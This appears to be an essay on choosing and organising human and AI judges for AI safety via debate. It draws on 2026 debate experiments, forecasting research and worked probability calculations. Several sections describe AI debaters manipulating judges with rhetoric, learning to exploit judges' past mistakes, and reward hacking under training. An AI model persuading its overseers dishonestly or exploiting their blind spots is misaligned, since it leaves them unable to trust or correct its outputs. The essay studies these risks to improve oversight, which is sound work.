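Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) report more worrying results in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They turned four detective stories into 68 debates. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story often thought he was guilty. The 369 participants never saw the stories. Each read one debate, said who they thought was guilty, and earned an extra 50 cents if they were right.

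In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style. It padded its case, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or kept framing everything else around its opening facts. The researchers gave this style to the truthful side in half of these debates and to the untruthful side in the other half, to separate the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The published figures imply that only about 52% of all verdicts were correct, and verdicts were no more accurate in the four debates without manipulation. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell from their study whether the debates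 helped.

An ordinary rhetorical flourish may have an effect smaller than 8.6 points, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none the other way. However, they didn't train the debaters on human verdicts or adapt the arguments to individual judges, either of which could make manipulation more effective.

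Liu and colleagues also report that 63% of verdicts were correct when the truthful side spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty, which were large. Among people who explained their verdicts, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and 29% about a missing briefcase. Showing every story in both orders would reveal how much of the gap is due to order.

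The differences between stories support Irving and Askell's concern that the threshold varies by question. Training an AI on these people's verdicts would reward it for being honest about the quarterback and dishonest about the briefcase.

### Do some people judge reliably better than others?

The Good Judgment Project could detect stable skill because its forecasters answered more than a hundred questions each. In both 2026 experiments, each participant judged only one debate. A participant who judged correctly may have been skilled, lucky or assigned an easy case. The experiments therefore measure how well people judge on average but can't show whether superjudges exist.

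An organisation can test for skill with known-answer questions, whose answers the organiser knows and the judges don't. A short test is very noisy. Suppose Nadia's true accuracy is 75% and Omar's is 65%, and each answers 40 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.65 × 0.35/40) = 0.102,

or about 10 points, as large as the real difference between them. Omar will score higher than Nadia about 13% of the time, and they will tie about 6% of the time. With 400 questions each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and Omar will come out ahead only about once in a thousand tests.

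Giving both judges the same questions makes the comparison more precise if they find the same ones hard. For example, if Nadia alone is right on 20% of 40 questions and Omar alone on 10%, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 8.5 points instead of 10.

Picking the best from a large pool makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose judges' true accuracy averages 65% with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is a guess, since the experiments above don't measure it. If an organisation tests everyone on 40 questions and keeps the top 10%, those people will average about 81% on the test but only about 70% on later questions. With 400 questions, they will average about 75% on the test and 73% on later questions.

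The mix of questions matters as well as their number. If 80% of the AI answers in a test are correct, someone who approves everything scores 80%. A more careful judge who approves 75% of the correct answers and rejects 75% of the wrong ones scores 75%, even though only she catches any errors. Organisers should therefore report separately how often each judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones. AISI raises the related problem that auditors looking for rare failures find it hard to stay attentive, because nearly everything they see is fine.

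### Looking for skill without known answers

Known-answer questions are most useful in subjects where organisers have a reliable source of truth, but human judges are most needed in subjects without one. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or known experts. Comparing forecasters with the consensus worked fairly well in tournaments, but it depends on the crowd usually being close to the truth.

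If 29% of people are right about the briefcase in one of Liu and colleagues' stories, two people picked at random give the same verdict 59% of the time (0.29² + 0.71²). On another of the stories, about a diamond necklace, 66% were right, so two people agree 55% of the time. Judges would thus agree slightly more often on the story that most of them got wrong. Over a set of questions split equally between cases like these two, someone who always sided with the majority would look like a perfect judge if judged by agreement with the majority, but would be right only half the time.

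High agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are accurate. Low agreement is more informative, because when two graders give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong.

Studies have found conflicting results on whether more confident judges are more accurate. Carro and colleagues pooled people who only read a debate with those who went on to discuss it with others. After the debate, 61.3% of their verdicts were correct. Among the roughly 28% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, so the rest must have been right about 56% of the time. Liu and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between confidence and accuracy, and the most confident people in their study were right less than half the time. More confident people were also somewhat more likely to choose the side that used manipulative rhetoric.

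One possible explanation is that confidence reflects how convincing the arguments were, and the detective debates contained persuasive cases for innocent suspects. If so, confidence might be a useful guide when debaters argue plainly but could mislead when they have learned what sounds convincing. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

Self-reported experience didn't identify good judges in the detective study either. People who had debated or judged debates before were no more accurate than others. Those who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% of those who didn't, but the difference was barely statistically significant and Liu and colleagues tested many such relationships. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise were equally uninformative.

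### Does the skill transfer, and can people learn it?

In principle, someone can judge arguments well without knowing much about the subject. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to carry over to other fields, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might. They count on this because good judges are chosen for use on questions that no test covers.

In the detective study, people who based their explanation mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who relied on something else, such as who had the opportunity to commit the crime. But 53 of the 56 people who relied on physical evidence were judging just two of the four stories, so this may not be a general skill worth teaching.

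| Story | Relied on physical evidence | Relied on something else |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond necklace | 85% correct (29 of 34) | 25% correct (4 of 16) |
| The missing quarterback | 63% correct (12 of 19) | 76% correct (31 of 41) |

The habit helped greatly in the necklace case, where heel marks pointed to the culprit, but not in the quarterback case. A judge who did very well on a test full of cases like the necklace might therefore do no better than others on different material. Tests should cover several subjects, and organisers should check whether people who score well in one subject also score well in the others.

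Teaching people to notice manipulation may also help less than expected. In the manipulated debates, only 30% of people correctly named the side that used the manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for everyone else, because manipulation supported the truth as often as it supported a lie in this experiment. Resisting manipulation would be more valuable if dishonest debaters used it more than honest ones did.

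A warning could also make judges suspicious of everything. In the debates without manipulation, 49% of people reported noticing manipulation, almost as many as the 55% in the manipulated debates. A good course would have to teach people to tell the two kinds of debate apart.

Liu and colleagues suggest a checklist that asks judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. They cite research on courtrooms in which such procedures reduced variation between judges' decisions. Judges can agree more without becoming more accurate, so the checklist's effect on accuracy needs its own test. The Good Judgment Project's randomised training experiment would be a good model.

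### Would superforecasters make good judges?

Skilled forecasters may also be good judges of AI outputs, because both tasks require people to weigh conflicting evidence, resist tempting mistakes and admit uncertainty. But forecasters gain much of their advantage by searching for news and updating their views, which someone who reads a fixed transcript can't do, so a person whose diligence makes her an excellent forecaster might be only an average judge.

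A direct test would give the same people both forecasting questions and AI debates with known answers, then correlate the two scores. If the true correlation between the skills is 0.5, the forecasting scores have a reliability of 0.8, and the scores from 40 debates have a reliability of 0.3, the measured correlation will average only about 0.24 (0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3)). Researchers would need about 130 people, each judging 40 debates, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller study could easily find no correlation even if superforecasters were better judges.

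### Are panels better than single judges?

Some participants in Carro and colleagues' experiment gave their own verdicts and then discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes, in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Of these participants, 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Other participants discussed the debate with two AI systems, each of which argued for one of the answers. The share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

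This fits the evidence from forecasting teams, because everyone had read the same transcript and had few facts to share that the others didn't know. A few minutes may also have been too little time.

The researchers also calculated how accurate the groups would have been if they had voted. After the debates, a majority vote would have been right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence 65.3%. Both were nearly 20 points more accurate than the same votes before the debates, and Carro and colleagues describe voting as having the largest gains of any group method. Most of that gain came from reading the debates. The individual verdicts behind the post-debate votes were already right 61.3% of the time, so a majority vote added about one point and a weighted vote about four. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would be too few to show that either improvement was real.

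If three judges are each right 61% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote should be right 66% of the time. Simple voting gained less than this, which could be bad luck, but judges who read the same persuasive argument are likely to make the same mistake.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most people, as Condorcet's theorem implies. A majority of three independent judges would be right 81% of the time about the quarterback but 20% of the time about the briefcase. Panels therefore amplify both good and bad judgement, much as Irving and Askell expect debate to do.

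### AI systems as judges

An organisation might prefer AI judges, which are cheaper and can work together in any number. In Carro and colleagues' study, several AI models were more accurate than people, but mostly because they could already answer the questions without the debates. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before reading a debate and 90% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and that of a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. Existing knowledge would help less on new scientific questions, where oversight matters most.

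The experiments with AI panels also show that discussion can lead a correct minority to abandon its answer. The researchers gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the subject and others a false one, then put them in panels of three. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief switched to it 17.7% of the time. Requiring these panels to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

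Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, and judges in the minority switched their answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Each judge also played the role of a person with a different background, so either the mixture of models or the mixture of roles could explain the improvement.

More accurate AI judges don't necessarily provide much more protection as a panel. In cooperative tasks that Beaumaster and Schrater studied, one model misread its teammates 11% of the time, and three copies of it all misread the same teammate 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misread the same teammate only about 0.15% of the time.

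### Judging something that learns to persuade

The comparison with forecasting is weakest when an AI system is trained on the judge's verdicts. Training strengthens whatever won approval before, so the system may learn to persuade the judge by exploiting her past mistakes, even if it has no intention to deceive. Forecasters don't face this problem, because world events don't adapt to their errors.

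Suppose an AI system produces 100 wrong answers. Ninety contain obvious mistakes, which the judge catches 90% of the time, and ten contain subtle ones, which she catches 20% of the time. She catches 83 in total. If training then discourages the kinds of answer she rejects, so that the next version's errors have the same mix as the ones she missed (9 obvious to 8 subtle), she catches only 57% of them. After another round she catches 29%. Her ability hasn't changed, and the system may be making fewer mistakes overall, but a growing share of them are subtle ones, which she usually misses.

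A forecaster's record remains a reasonable guide to her accuracy next year because events don't adapt to her, whereas a judge's record can go out of date as soon as developers train a new model on her verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research, and lists optimisation pressure as one reason their errors may be harder to find than human researchers' errors.

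Experiments provide some evidence of this. AISI describes trials at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language, or by building long arguments whose flaws were hard to locate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the AI judge. They also cite a more encouraging study from the same year by Kenton and colleagues, in which training through debate led to less reward hacking (earning rewards in ways a system's designers didn't intend) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

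Testing judges against human debaters has a related weakness, because a judge who can see through human experts may still fail against an AI system that is better at persuasion. Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters because AI systems in 2019 couldn't argue well enough. They also warned that honest debaters might win an experiment only because their opponents hadn't yet learned to lie well. Carro, Liu and their colleagues didn't train their AI debaters to win, so their experiments have the same limitation.

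### Choosing and organising judges

The forecasting research and the debate experiments suggest a procedure, although no study has tested all of it together.

Organisations should select judges by their results on a long series of known-answer questions, not by their confidence, debating experience or reputation. Liu and colleagues' study of judges gives some support to the advice against relying on experience. The advice to use a long series is an inference from forecasting and from the arithmetic above. An organisation that collects thousands of human ratings can mix several hundred known-answer questions into the normal work. It should include false answers backed by persuasive arguments, and replace the questions whenever it trains a new model.

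A small panel may be a better use of resources than a short screening test. In the earlier example, judges chosen with 40 questions were later right 70% of the time. A majority of three unselected judges, each right 65% of the time, would be right 72% of the time if their errors were independent. If the same argument led all three to the same verdict on 30% of questions, and they were still right on 65% of those, the panel's accuracy would fall to 70%. These figures are calculations, not results from real panels.

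Judges should record a verdict and a level of confidence before they talk to each other. Laboratory studies of people estimating quantities support this. Carro and colleagues' judges all did it, so their experiment did not test whether it helps. It would also be sensible to show half the panel the debate in the opposite order, so that any advantage from speaking first would tend to cancel out.

The organisation can start by counting votes without discussion, because the only human judging experiment described here that tested discussion found no benefit. If it wants discussion, theory and the experiments with AI forecasters suggest giving the judges different evidence to check, having them exchange reasons once, and then taking private final votes. It shouldn't require consensus. That advice has been tested only on AI judges. Weighting votes by confidence is reasonable once the organisation's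 records show that its confident judges are more accurate.

Disagreement among judges can also help identify cases that need more work. If three independent judges are each right 65% of the time, they all agree in about a third of cases, and those unanimous verdicts are right 86% of the time. When they split, the majority is right only 65% of the time, no better than a single judge. Irving and Askell suggest that when people disagree about a potentially dangerous action, the safest response is usually to delay it and gather more information.

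However, unanimous judges can still be wrong. On a question as misleading as the missing briefcase, three independent judges would agree 38% of the time, and 94% of those unanimous verdicts would be wrong. The organisation should therefore also investigate a random sample of unanimous verdicts, using experts, experiments or more time than the judges had. These checks can supply new known-answer questions, including examples of errors that the current judges miss.
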